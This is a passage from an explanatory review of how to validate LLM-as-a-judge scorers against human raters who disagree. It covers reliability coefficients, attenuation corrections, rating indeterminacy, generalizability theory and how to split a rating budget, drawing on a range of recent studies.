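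The judge was compared with the mean of four raters and each person with the mean of three, but this gives the judge only a small advantage. Its correlation with a mean of three would be about 0.68, still above that of the best of the four people. The paper also compares the judge's weighted kappa against the majority rating (0.729) with the average kappa between pairs of people (0.531), although agreement with a majority is not equivalent to agreement with an individual. The judge's kappa against individual people ranges from 0.532 to 0.581, so it still leads in this sample, but by much less than in the paper's comparison.

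The sample contains equal numbers of images that the judge scored 0, 1 and 2. This even spread affects how strongly the judge's scores can correlate with anything else, so the correlation in the full set of 3,110 images could be higher or lower.

A second experiment revealed a disagreement between the judge and human raters that these agreement statistics had missed. Xu and colleagues tested whether a short, correct description of the subject produces better images than the generator's own reasoning. The judge preferred the images from the short description by 0.38 points (standard error 0.11), but two people who scored the images for the same 40 prompts found a difference of only 0.03 (standard error 0.11). Xu and colleagues dropped the claim that the short description was better and now say only that the two are equally good.

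The judge could match the panel well across 168 varied images and still favour one kind of image by about a third of a point, because the overall correlation depends mostly on large differences, such as whether the picture shows the right animal. An earlier test found no sign of bias towards particular kinds of text, but with 21 images for each kind it could not have detected a bias smaller than about 0.45 points. When a study relies on a judge to compare two conditions, people also need to score images from those two conditions.

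### When a low correlation counts against the scorer

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) reach a much more negative conclusion about automated judges. They collected 441 human evaluations of 200 short stories, half written by people and half by language models. Each evaluation rated creativity and ten related qualities from 1 to 5. Llama 3.3 70B rated the same stories. For the human-written stories, Kendall's tau between the model's ratings and the human ratings was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. They call this kind of judge "fundamentally unreliable" for assessing creativity without human involvement.

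The paper does not report how well the readers agreed with one another, so these correlations have no benchmark. The stories received 2.21 evaluations on average, and panels this small give noisy scores. One can still work out what the correlations would mean at different levels of reader reliability. If the scores are roughly normal, a tau of 0.23 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.35, and a tau of 0.31 to about 0.47.

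| Assumed reliability of one reader | Correlation of a perfect judge | Correlation of a judge as good as one reader | Estimated true-score correlation, creativity | Estimated true-score correlation, elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

If one reader's reliability is 0.10, the judge is far better than a reader at assessing the creativity of human-written stories. But the value above 1 for elaboration shows that 0.10 must be slightly too low or the observed correlation slightly too high. At 0.25, the judge assesses creativity about as well as one reader does, and at 0.40 it does worse. PainterBench found a single-rater consistency of 0.25 for the creativity of drawings, which suggests that the middle row is realistic. The true value for these stories could be lower, because a different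 set of readers rated each story, so differences in their leniency also count as noise.

Reader disagreement is a much less convincing explanation for the judge's low correlation with readers on surprise. The published p-value implies a 95 per cent interval for tau of about −0.11 to 0.13. Even the top of that interval gives a true-score correlation of only about 0.3 if reader reliability is 0.25, or 0.45 if it is 0.10. The judge's scores for surprise therefore follow readers' opinions weakly at best, unless the readers hardly agreed at all on which stories were surprising.

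The judge gave every AI-written story 5 out of 5 for creativity and for five other qualities. Identical scores can't rank the stories, so the problem here is clearly the judge, and more reliable readers would make no difference.

Tutone and colleagues also argue that the judge is biased towards AI-written stories. The judge's average scores were higher for AI-written stories on all eleven qualities, and on nine of them the difference was larger than in the readers' ratings. For novelty, the difference was 0.70 points for the judge and 0.15 for readers. Low reliability does not undermine this comparison, because noise in human ratings does not systematically raise or lower an average over 100 stories.

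Creativity is an exception. The judge's scores averaged 4.90 for human-written stories and 5.00 for AI-written ones, a gap of 0.10. The readers' scores averaged 3.16 and 3.27, a gap of 0.11. Only the judge's gap is statistically significant, because its scores hardly vary. That gap might have been larger on a longer scale, since the human-written stories already scored close to the maximum.

The ratings are public, so the missing reliability coefficient would be easy to add. It should be a one-way ICC or a coefficient suited to incomplete designs, because not every story had the same readers.

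### A high correlation with raters who do not seem to agree

In a study of medical dialogues in French, two people rated each of 12 dialogues, and the human ICCs for three measures were 0.131, −0.134 and −0.040. Yet on the third measure, the automated judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the human ratings. This is puzzling because, if the human ratings contained no information about the dialogues, the judge's ratings should not have correlated with them.

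An ICC of −0.040 from 12 dialogues is an imprecise estimate of the true reliability. Under a one-way model, its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5. If the true ICC were at the top of that interval, the mean of two ratings would have a reliability of about 0.7, and a perfect scorer would correlate with that mean at about 0.83. A correlation of 0.76 is possible in that case, but it is also imprecise, with an interval from about 0.33 to 0.93.

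Chance could explain part of the result but probably not all of it. If the true correlation were zero, about one in 250 studies of this size would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.76. More likely, the raters agreed better than the estimated ICC suggests, and chance raised the judge's correlation somewhat.

The judge's scores could also have correlated with each rater's for a different reason. Suppose one rater scores mainly for empathy and the other for clarity, so their scores are unrelated. A judge whose scores reflect both qualities could correlate at 0.54 with each rater and at 0.76 with their mean. The mean would then be a reasonable target for this pair, but another pair might look for other qualities and produce a different ranking.

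Neither explanation justifies reporting 0.76 as evidence that the judge is accurate. The researchers can't correct for attenuation, because that would require taking the square root of a negative number. They would need more dialogues and a second pair of raters to settle the question.

### The scorer as one more rater

Another approach is to calculate the ICC for the human raters, then recalculate it with the automated scorer added as an extra rater. The result depends heavily on the form of the ICC, so a coefficient that hardly changes doesn't necessarily show that the scorer is interchangeable with a person.

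The correlations in Mukherjee and colleagues' study show why. The table estimates the consistency coefficients for the three people alone, after adding a typical judge, and after adding a fourth person who agrees with the others as well as they agree among themselves:

| Quality | ICC(3,1), three people | ICC(3,1), with a judge | ICC(3,3), three people | ICC(3,4), with a judge | ICC(3,4), with a fourth person |
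|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Adding the judge lowers the single-measures coefficient in every case, because the judge agrees with people less than they agree with each other. The average-measures coefficient rises for task quality and barely changes for the other two, because the ratings are now averaged over four raters instead of three. A researcher who looked only at the average-measures values might conclude that the judge agrees well with the human raters. Comparing the judge with a fourth person avoids this mistake. For linguistic acceptability, the panel's average-measures coefficient is 0.61 with the judge but would be 0.69 with another person.

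When the panel is large, adding a scorer can change even the single-measures ICC very little, whether the scorer is good or poor. The 16 managers form 120 pairs, and an automated scorer adds only 16 more. If it correlates at 0.33 with each manager, the average correlation over all pairs rises only from 0.158 to 0.178, although the scorer agrees with the managers about twice as well as they agree with one another. A very poor scorer could lower the average by just as little. Comparing the average correlation between the scorer and the people with the average correlation between people is more informative.

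Adding a judge that gives much lower scores than people do can sharply reduce ICC(2,1), even if the judge ranks the targets perfectly, so researchers should report ICC(3,1) as well.

Ozturk Birim and colleagues decline to use reliability coefficients for several raters, because these assume that the raters are interchangeable and use the scale in the same way. They cite Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, who argue this in *Beyond Correlation* (2025). The objection is sound if the combined ICC is meant to describe a population of raters, since four people and a language model are not a sample from any obvious population. But the change in the ICC when the model is added can still indicate whether this model resembles these people, as long as nobody treats the new value as the reliability of human judgement.

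Even a clear increase in the single-measures ICC does not establish that the scorer is valid, because the scorer may share the raters' biases.

### How uncertain labels can flatter a scorer

Elangovan and colleagues also show that a single overall agreement figure can make an automated scorer look better than it is. When human labels are uncertain for many targets, the scorer may seem to agree with the human majority at least as well as people agree with each other. On targets that people label consistently, its agreement can be well below theirs.

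An invented example with yes-or-no questions shows how this can happen. On clear questions, two people agree 98 per cent of the time, and the scorer agrees with the majority of three people 85 per cent of the time. On unclear questions, each person has a 60 per cent chance of giving the more popular answer, and the scorer always gives it. Two people then agree 52 per cent of the time, but the scorer agrees with the majority of three 65 per cent of the time.

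| Share of questions that are unclear | Two people agree | Scorer agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 93% | 83% |

The scorer is the same in all three rows. It gets about one in seven of the clear questions wrong, although people almost never disagree on them, and these mistakes are hard to see in a set made up mostly of unclear questions. Part of its apparent lead also comes from the mismatched reference, because the scorer is compared with the majority of three raters and each person with only one colleague.

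Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for targets with more and less certain human labels. This would show the scorer's errors on clear questions, which often matter most in practice. For example, it is worse for a safety judge to miss an obviously dangerous answer than to disagree with most raters on a close case.

If a researcher defines clear questions as those on which all three people agreed, human agreement in that group is 100 per cent by definition, and almost any scorer will fall short of it. The group will also include some unclear questions by chance, since in the example three people give the same answer to 28 per cent of the unclear questions. Using some raters to sort the questions and others to measure agreement would test the scorer and the people in the same way.

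## Whether low reliability rules out human judgement as the benchmark

When human raters barely agree with one another, a developer may doubt that an automated scorer should have to agree with them. The argument against using human ratings as the benchmark goes like this:

1. A benchmark must distinguish better targets from worse ones.
2. An ICC below 0.2 shows that human ratings barely do so.
3. Matching human ratings is therefore no evidence that a scorer recognises quality.

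Some developers might add that an automated scorer gives the same score every time, so it would make a better benchmark than people do.

### What the benchmark has to distinguish

A benchmark has to distinguish better from worse, but the ICC may describe different targets from the ones the benchmark needs to compare. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two chatbots people prefer. Chatbot A's replies average 0.3 standard deviations higher than chatbot B's, and a different person rates each reply. The difference between the chatbots accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variance in ratings. With 400 ratings per chatbot, however, the standard error of the difference is 0.07 standard deviations, so A's lead would be clear, even though the same ratings could not reliably show which of two individual replies was better.

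### Whether a low ICC shows that ratings barely distinguish targets

The mean of a large panel can be reliable even when the single-measures ICC is below 0.2, because averaging removes much of the noise. Combining several judgements of the same target, such as scores on separate criteria, can help too. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, analysed 631 German-language answers that students wrote after searching the web for evidence. On one economics task, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.035 for whether an answer reached a clear conclusion and 0.173 for whether its economic argument was coherent. For the overall score, which averages the separate criteria, alpha was 0.653.

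Reliability may also be low because the targets hardly differ. Four of the yes-or-no criteria in this study have an ICC(3,k) below 0.2, yet all the raters gave the same verdict on 79 to 96 per cent of the answers. For one criterion the ICC(3,3) is zero, and the published coefficients imply that this is because one rater disagreed with the other two on two answers. These raters might reliably distinguish answers that varied more.

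The premise holds if the mean rating that researchers use has a reliability below 0.2 and the targets vary as much as those the scorer will face. This is a much narrower case than an ICC below 0.2.

### Whether a match is then worthless

A scorer's correlation with unreliable human ratings can still be evidence that it follows average opinion. If the raters' errors are unrelated to the scorer's, they lower the correlation between ratings and scores but do not create one. Suppose a scorer correlates at 0.30 with reference ratings whose reliability is known to be 0.2. With 400 targets, the estimated true-score correlation is 0.67, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.47 to 0.86, which is good evidence. With 30 targets, the interval for the observed correlation runs from −0.07 to 0.60, so the same correlation is almost no evidence.

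Average opinion is not always the same as quality. Whether a program runs or a cited article exists does not depend on what raters think, so if they disagree, a researcher should check the facts instead. But a joke can't be funny if nobody finds it funny, and beauty seems to be similar. Helpfulness falls in between, because a researcher can observe whether a user solved their problem, but only the user can report whether the explanation made sense.

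When human responses define a quality, such as how funny a joke is, greater consistency than people doesn't by itself make a scorer a better measure of it. Individual ratings can still be wrong, for instance if someone misreads the joke. An automated scorer may also predict the average response better than any one person could, but showing this requires data on how people respond.

### A scorer that counts words

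High reliability alone does not make a rating method a good benchmark. A program that rates answers by counting their words gives the same answer the same score every time, so the ICC between its repeated scores is 1.00. No panel of people rating humour could be more reliable, but word count does not measure how funny an answer is.

Low human reliability makes such a scorer surprisingly hard to detect. Suppose people like detail, so that average opinion correlates at 0.40 with length:

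| Reliability of one rater | Correlation of two raters | Correlation of the word counter and one rater |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

When raters are unreliable, the word counter predicts average opinion about as well as one rater does, though it is clearly worse than a reliable rater. Averaging 50 raters would raise their correlation with average opinion to 0.96, while averaging 50 copies of the word counter would leave it at 0.40. And a developer who trained a chatbot to score well on the word counter would only get longer answers.

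Human preferences are partly predictable from superficial features. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred in MT-Bench, a widely used test set. The predictions matched 67.4 per cent of the human votes, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. This does not show whether people reward those features or whether better answers tend to have them. In another test set, RewardBench, the designers tried to prevent an advantage for long answers, and always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7 per cent of the time.

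Length affects some automated scorers more than others. *MMReview* (2025) found that language models gave longer research manuscripts higher scores, which did not match human reviewers' judgements. In *DEER* (2025), which covers 800 AI-written reports on 50 tasks, length had little association with the automated scores for most tasks. Researchers can check for a length effect by including a word counter in the comparison, as *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) does. If a language model matches the reference no better than the word counter does, the comparison gives no evidence that its scores reflect anything besides length.

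### Consistent judges that miss what matters

A stronger test is to edit the targets and see which edits change the scores. Chen and colleagues did this with seven language models that judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only formatting, tone or word order. Others made the claim too strong, for example by removing "may" or by extending a result from one river basin to all basins. Three people checked whether each edit changed what was claimed.

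On average, the judges kept their verdict for 94.5 per cent of the irrelevant edits but changed it for only 31.9 per cent of the relevant ones. The first figure is high partly because the researchers set each judge's threshold to ignore at least 90 per cent of irrelevant edits. A judge that never changed its verdict would score 100 per cent on the irrelevant edits and zero on the relevant ones. Even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44 per cent of the relevant edits.

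The experiment could not test the effect of padding a claim with extra words. The three people disagreed too often about whether the padding had changed the claim, so Chen and colleagues excluded those edits.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* gives an example of repeatability without validity. Its two judges gave identical scores in three runs for 97.3 and 92.3 per cent of answers, but correlated only weakly with the average human score. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the weak correlation, because the ICC(2,9) for the nine raters was 0.996, which is remarkably high for a 100-point scale. Average human opinion therefore accounts for only about 0.09 of the judges' correlation of 0.531 with each other.

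*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found a similar pattern for graduate students' essays, where language models agreed with one another much more than with human assessors. A badly chosen question can cause such shared errors. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) set out to count false statements made by AI agents, but the judge looked for any statement that conflicted with the facts, so it also counted correct reports of somebody else's mistake. Three capable models reproduced the error, so a high ICC among them would not have shown that their judgements were correct.

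### Whether disagreement is error

So far, disagreement has counted as noise around a true score. Chew and colleagues contrast two ways of understanding it. In the first, each target has one correct label, and a rater who gives another label has made an error. In the second, each rater has their own correct label:

rater's own truth = shared truth + rater's stable departure from it

A rater then makes an error only by giving a label that doesn't match their own considered view.

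The true score in reliability formulas is an average opinion, so it exists even when there is no correct answer. The dispute is about whether a rater who departs from it is mistaken. Disliking a popular joke isn't a mistake in the way that overlooking a diagnosis in a student's answer is. One practical test is whether the rater would withdraw the rating after checking the facts or hearing other people's reasons.

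Chew and colleagues applied both definitions of error to the labels that four annotators gave 500 pairs of sentences. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times as high for pairs the researchers classed as ambiguous as for other pairs. This is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves. But the odds that annotators rejected their own label two months later were about a third lower for ambiguous pairs, so many of the apparent errors were opinions the annotators still held.

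They conclude that individual truths describe these data better than a single shared truth, but the evidence is mixed. In their model of who accepted whose labels, the largest variance (1.16) came from how readily each annotator accepted labels in general, which could just reflect how strict they are. Differences between the sentence pairs contributed 0.94, and the tendency of particular annotators to accept each other's labels only 0.23. They also warn that stable disagreement does not prove that several answers are right. Two annotators might agree because they share a bad habit, or disagree because only one is an expert.

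### When one rater considers several ratings reasonable

Both views assume that each rater has one right answer in mind. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. A rating is indeterminate if a rater considers more than one option reasonable, perhaps because a chatbot's reply lacks context or because nobody has fully defined "toxic". Most studies make raters choose one option anyway. Guerdan and colleagues call this a forced choice and contrast it with a response set, in which the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply.

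Forced choices can produce a low ICC even when raters agree completely about which options are reasonable. Suppose all raters agree that 10 of 100 replies are clearly helpful, 10 are clearly unhelpful, and the other 80 could reasonably get either label. If raters choose labels at random for those 80, the single-measures ICC is 0.20.

Forced choices can also favour the wrong automated judge. In this invented example, people and two judges assess one reply, and the judges' percentages come from repeated runs:

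| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Choose "toxic" if forced | Accept "toxic" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Judge A | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Judge B | 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% | 60% |

Judge B's assessment of the reply matches people's exactly. But when forced to pick one label, people who consider both reasonable choose "not toxic", while judge B chooses "toxic". Scoring the judges against the majority of people's forced choices therefore marks judge A right and judge B wrong. Yet only judge B would give the correct decision for a platform that wanted to remove replies that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic.

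Collecting more forced-choice ratings would not solve the problem. If 30 per cent of people choose "toxic", a researcher can't tell how many of the others would also have accepted that label. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal which sets of labels raters find reasonable only if the task has an option for every possible set, such as a "maybe" that raters must use when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

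They tested the consequences with eight language models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each model rated every item ten times in both formats. The models differed greatly in how they resolved uncertain cases. For example, when a model's forced choice was "not fluent" for a summary, the estimated chance that its response set also included "fluent" ranged from 10 to 53 per cent across models.

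The existing human ratings were all forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the missing response sets. They varied the chance that a person who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and then checked which judge each measure of agreement selected:

- **Toxicity:** Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first when the researchers compared forced choices. Mistral Small was actually the best at reproducing people's decisions about what to remove, but forced choices ranked it seventh of eight. Claude's decisions were 30 per cent less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.
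- **Fluency of summaries:** One measure based on forced choices selected GPT-3.5 Turbo over the less biased Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

These results show that evaluating with forced choices can lead to selecting a much worse judge, but not how often this happens in practice, because nobody asked the human raters which options they considered reasonable. The simulation also assumed that people resolved uncertainty the same way for every item in a task.

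Guerdan and colleagues recommend defining tasks fully where possible and collecting response sets where it isn't. Researchers who already have forced choices can correct most of the problem by collecting both kinds of rating for a small subset. In the simulations, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as complete response sets. If only forced choices are available, Guerdan and colleagues suggest comparing the full distribution of ratings instead of majority labels.

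### Predicting the distribution of ratings

Two jokes can both average 3 out of 5, one because everybody finds it mediocre and the other because half the audience gives it 1 and half gives it 5. The average doesn't show this difference, but a scorer that predicts the share of people who will choose each rating can.

However, a distribution does not rank the jokes, so somebody still has to decide whether a divisive joke is better than a mediocre one. The observed distribution also includes careless ratings, so a scorer can gain by reproducing people's mistakes. Estimating a distribution also takes many raters. If a population is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, three raters will still be unanimous a quarter of the time.

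If 60 per cent of people would label a text "joy", even a perfect classifier will disagree with a randomly chosen person at least 40 per cent of the time. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) estimated this unavoidable error for GoEmotions, a collection of texts with an average of 3.4 annotators each. A standard classifier had an error rate of 38.8 per cent when the emotions were grouped into seven classes.

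Estimates of how much of that error was unavoidable ranged from 38 to 103 per cent, depending on the statistical method. A figure above 100 per cent is impossible, since a classifier can't make fewer errors than the unavoidable minimum. The same classifier could therefore seem to have plenty of room for improvement or none at all, depending on the method. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks is that at least about 33 per cent of the error is unavoidable.

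Even that limit applies only to this group of annotators, these labels and what can be judged from the text alone. Separating real ambiguity from careless labelling is also difficult with so few annotators. Inoshita found similar uncertainty for offensiveness and irony.

### Predicting a particular person's rating

A scorer can instead predict how one person will rate a target. Inoshita cites Davani and colleagues (2022), who predicted individual annotators' labels before combining them. Predicting individual ratings makes sense for a recommendation system, where a user's own taste matters more than the average.

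The beauty ratings from the section on causes show how much a scorer can gain from using a person's own taste. For faces, a scorer based only on average opinion could correlate with one person's ratings at no more than 0.58, the square root of the correlation between two people. A scorer that also used that person's stable taste could reach 0.79. For computer-generated objects, the limits were 0 and 0.70, so human judgement was a good benchmark for which object a particular person would prefer but useless for which was more beautiful in general. People may have remembered their first ratings, which would make the limits of 0.79 and 0.70 too high.

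This approach needs many ratings from each person and cannot predict the tastes of someone who has provided none. It also does not determine which of two essays should get the higher mark when people disagree, even if it correctly predicts each person's preference.

### Treating every rating as equally plausible

Baumartz and colleagues had no agreed marks for the students' answers, so they treated each rater's mark as an equally plausible reference. Two to five people had marked each answer. The researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the human raters, replaced one of them with a language model and calculated it again. They did this for 103 criteria, using 15 models with various prompts.

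For 91 of the criteria, at least one replacement left agreement as high as before or higher. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers tried about 200 replacements per criterion and only 14.6 per cent of all replacements avoided lowering agreement. To pass, a model also only had to agree with the other raters as well as the rater who agreed with them least. If that rater's marks were unrelated to everybody else's, random marks would pass about half the time. Baumartz and colleagues acknowledge that these are best-case results and that passing is easier where people disagree.

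They also used a stricter method, the Alternative Annotator Test, which compares how well a model and a human rater match the remaining raters, with some allowance for the cost of human work. A model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the human raters. For 90 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed, although the researchers again picked the best of dozens for each criterion.

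Treating all the ratings as plausible avoids having to invent a correct mark, but it leaves no way to test whether a rating is correct. Baumartz and colleagues point out that agreement may rise because a model has replaced the only rater who marked an answer correctly, or fall because the model is more accurate than the human raters.

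## Getting usable evidence from raters who disagree

A researcher with a low ICC can collect more ratings, compare whole systems instead of single outputs, improve the rubric or scale, or adjust scores for differences between raters. The best remedy depends on why the ICC is low. For example, extra raters average out careless mistakes, but a clearer rubric helps more if raters are scoring different qualities under the same name.

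### More raters or more tasks

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how adding raters affects reliability when nothing else changes. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, handles several sources of error at once. As ten Hove and colleagues explain, a generalizability study first estimates how much variance comes from each source, such as raters and tasks. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict how reliable scores would be under other designs.

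Suppose several raters score each student's answers to several tasks. For comparing students, the error variance of a student's average is

V(student × task) ÷ tasks + V(student × rater) ÷ raters + V(residual) ÷ (tasks × raters)

Adding raters shrinks the last two terms but not the first, which arises because a student may do unusually well on one task and badly on another.

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, analysed stories and emails that 30 US college students wrote in Chinese. Two trained people and seven language models scored them. For the human scores of emails, the four variances were 0.504 for students, 0.297 for student × task, 0.054 for student × rater and 0.088 for the residual. These give the following reliabilities:

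| Email tasks | Human raters | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.72 |

One rater who marks two emails by a student gives a more reliable score than any number of raters who mark only one. An ordinary interrater coefficient doesn't reflect this, because it counts the student's luck with a particular task as part of the true score. For a single email task, that coefficient is 0.85, but the reliability is only 0.53 if the score is meant to describe how well the student writes emails in general.

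Adding raters can make scores less reliable. For emails, the average of one person and two language models was less reliable than the average of one person and one model, because the models were less reliable and had two-thirds of the weight instead of half. The sample of 30 students is small, so the exact values are uncertain.

### Splitting a budget of 600 ratings

Suppose a researcher can pay for 600 ratings of a chatbot's replies. Single ratings have a reliability of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 1, and all raters are equally strict.

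| Replies | Raters per reply | Reliability of a reply's mean | Standard error of the single-rater ICC | Standard error of the chatbot's average | Evidence that a scorer follows true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 0.15 | cannot be estimated | 0.041 | 5.8 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.51 | 0.039 | 0.054 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 12 | 0.68 | 0.040 | 0.066 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.84 | 0.050 | 0.094 | 2.6 |

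The last column shows roughly how many standard errors above zero an automated scorer's correlation with the mean ratings would be if its true-score correlation were 0.6.

To score particular replies, a researcher needs many raters for each. To measure the chatbot's average quality or test a scorer, the researcher does better with more replies and fewer ratings of each. But an ICC can't be calculated with only one rating per reply, and ten Hove and colleagues advise at least three raters for an accurate estimate. For a fixed total number of ratings, the single-rater ICC is most precise with about 1 + 1/ρ₁ raters per target, where ρ₁ is one rater's reliability, which gives between seven and eight raters here. Three raters and 200 replies would be a good compromise for checking a scorer.

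The best way to divide a rating budget between items and raters changes if the researcher wants to compare distributions of opinion. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons of two models by resampling real human ratings. One model responded as people did, and the other had 30 per cent of its responses randomly altered. In a set of conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, 1,000 ratings were enough to tell the models apart by how well they matched the distribution of human responses. The lowest p-value at that budget came from having 100 people rate each of ten conversations. Telling the models apart by majority label took 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters per conversation.

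### Comparing systems instead of single outputs

In the previous section's example, chatbot A's replies average 0.3 standard deviations higher than chatbot B's. If 200 replies from each chatbot get one rating each, all from different people, the standard error of the difference is √(1/200 + 1/200), or 0.1. The expected difference is then three standard errors, which gives the study about an 85 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. But in a randomly chosen pair of rated replies, one from each chatbot, A's would have the higher rating only about 58 per cent of the time.

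Most studies use a few raters who each score many replies, so it matters who scores which chatbot. The next table assumes that strictness accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in ratings:

| Raters | Standard error of the difference | A's lead of 0.3, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| A different person for every reply | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Five people for A and five others for B | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| The same five people for both | 0.09 | 3.4 |
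| The same five people, who differ in how much they prefer A | 0.16 | 1.9 |

With separate panels, A could lead just because its five raters were more lenient. Scoring more replies would hardly help, since differences in strictness alone contribute 0.28 to the standard error. If the same people score both chatbots in equal proportions, their strictness cancels out, but their individual preferences between the chatbots still add error, which only more raters would reduce. The last row assumes that these preferences have a standard deviation of 0.3.

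Research on machine translation supports using the same raters for each system being compared. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found that comparisons were more accurate when raters scored each system's translations of the same sentences, and more accurate still when the same people scored every translation of a given sentence. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) uses a within-subject design to reduce rater bias. The design comes from *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), which studied how to get the same ranking of systems when an evaluation is repeated.

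The statistical test also needs to account for who gave each rating. When Pandita and colleagues kept the same raters across all the conversations in a simulated study, the lowest p-value for majority labels with 5,000 ratings was 0.045. It fell to 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation, as if nobody had rated more than one. In another dataset, people had rated comments in batches of 20. If the test ignored the batches, 500 ratings seemed enough for a significant difference in majority labels, but it took 2,500 when the test accounted for them.

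Preferences between systems also limit what a single automated judge can establish. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used about 350,000 judgements to separate the variance due to systems, prompts and language-model judges. With one judge and unlimited prompts, the reliability of the systems' average scores cannot exceed

V(system) ÷ [V(system) + V(system × judge)]

On MT-Bench, this ceiling was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges. With 30 prompts, it would take 25 such judges to reach a reliability of 0.8. Three of the nine were a deliberately weak judge, an older model and a duplicate of another judge. Without them, the ceiling was just under 0.80 and five judges were enough.

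Anand calculates from the nine judges' scores that two systems need to differ by 0.63 points on a 0–5 scale for one judge's scores on 30 MT-Bench prompts to show a significant difference. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand collected were smaller, with a median of 0.17 points. Some of these improvements may still be real, because the calculation uses 42 varied systems, whereas papers often compare two versions of the same model. A judge's preferences for that model might largely cancel out in such a comparison. But a researcher who relies on one judge can't rule out that another would reverse a small difference.

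A ranking of systems can become stable before their scores are precise. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) evaluated synthetic speech in Indian languages. With seven systems, the ranking from about 100 raters correlated at 0.95 or more with the ranking from the full study. With five systems, reaching that correlation took about 200 raters. The smaller samples presumably came from the full set of raters, so rankings from two independent studies would probably agree less closely. The study warns against relying on small differences between systems ranked next to each other.

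### Choosing targets that differ

If the targets are too alike, a researcher can add more varied ones or choose prompts that bring out differences. Anand selected prompts on which systems' scores differed widely. In the main study, differences between systems then accounted for 16.6 per cent of the variance in scores, compared with 4.5 per cent on MT-Bench.

However, selecting prompts this way changes what the benchmark measures. Prompts that every system handles equally well don't help rank the systems, but they may be most of what users ask. A selected set can therefore show which system is better on difficult or unusual requests while exaggerating the difference in everyday use.

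Adding very different systems to a comparison can also raise agreement without helping anyone choose between the best ones. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of long answers to research questions, found higher agreement among people, and between people and an automated judge, when it compared only the most distinct systems. When it compared only the best systems, the judge agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Researchers should calculate agreement for the systems they need to tell apart.

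### Clearer rubrics

A detailed rubric can help if raters interpret a quality differently. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built such rubrics from existing human ratings. They had a reasoning model rate each text 16 times and explain every rating, then kept the first explanation whose rating matched the human one. Another language model turned a sample of these explanations into step-by-step instructions and a fuller description of each point on the scale.

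Four language models rated new texts with the original and revised rubrics. The paper reports "ICC3", which usually means ICC(3,1):

| Task | Among the four models, original | Among the four models, revised | Model and human ratings, original | Model and human ratings, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of stories | 0.613 | 0.700 | 0.497 | 0.571 |
| Engagement of stories | 0.883 | 0.810 | 0.514 | 0.559 |
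| Factual consistency of summaries | 0.405 | 0.501 | 0.150 | 0.178 |
| Correctness of chatbot replies | 0.578 | 0.649 | 0.451 | 0.485 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 0.580 | 0.621 | 0.388 | 0.429 |

The average gains are small. For engagement, the models agreed less with one another but more with people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original rubric had encouraged a shared bias, which would make the fall in agreement among the models an improvement. For factual consistency, the revised rubric raised agreement among the models to 0.50, but their agreement with people stayed below 0.2.

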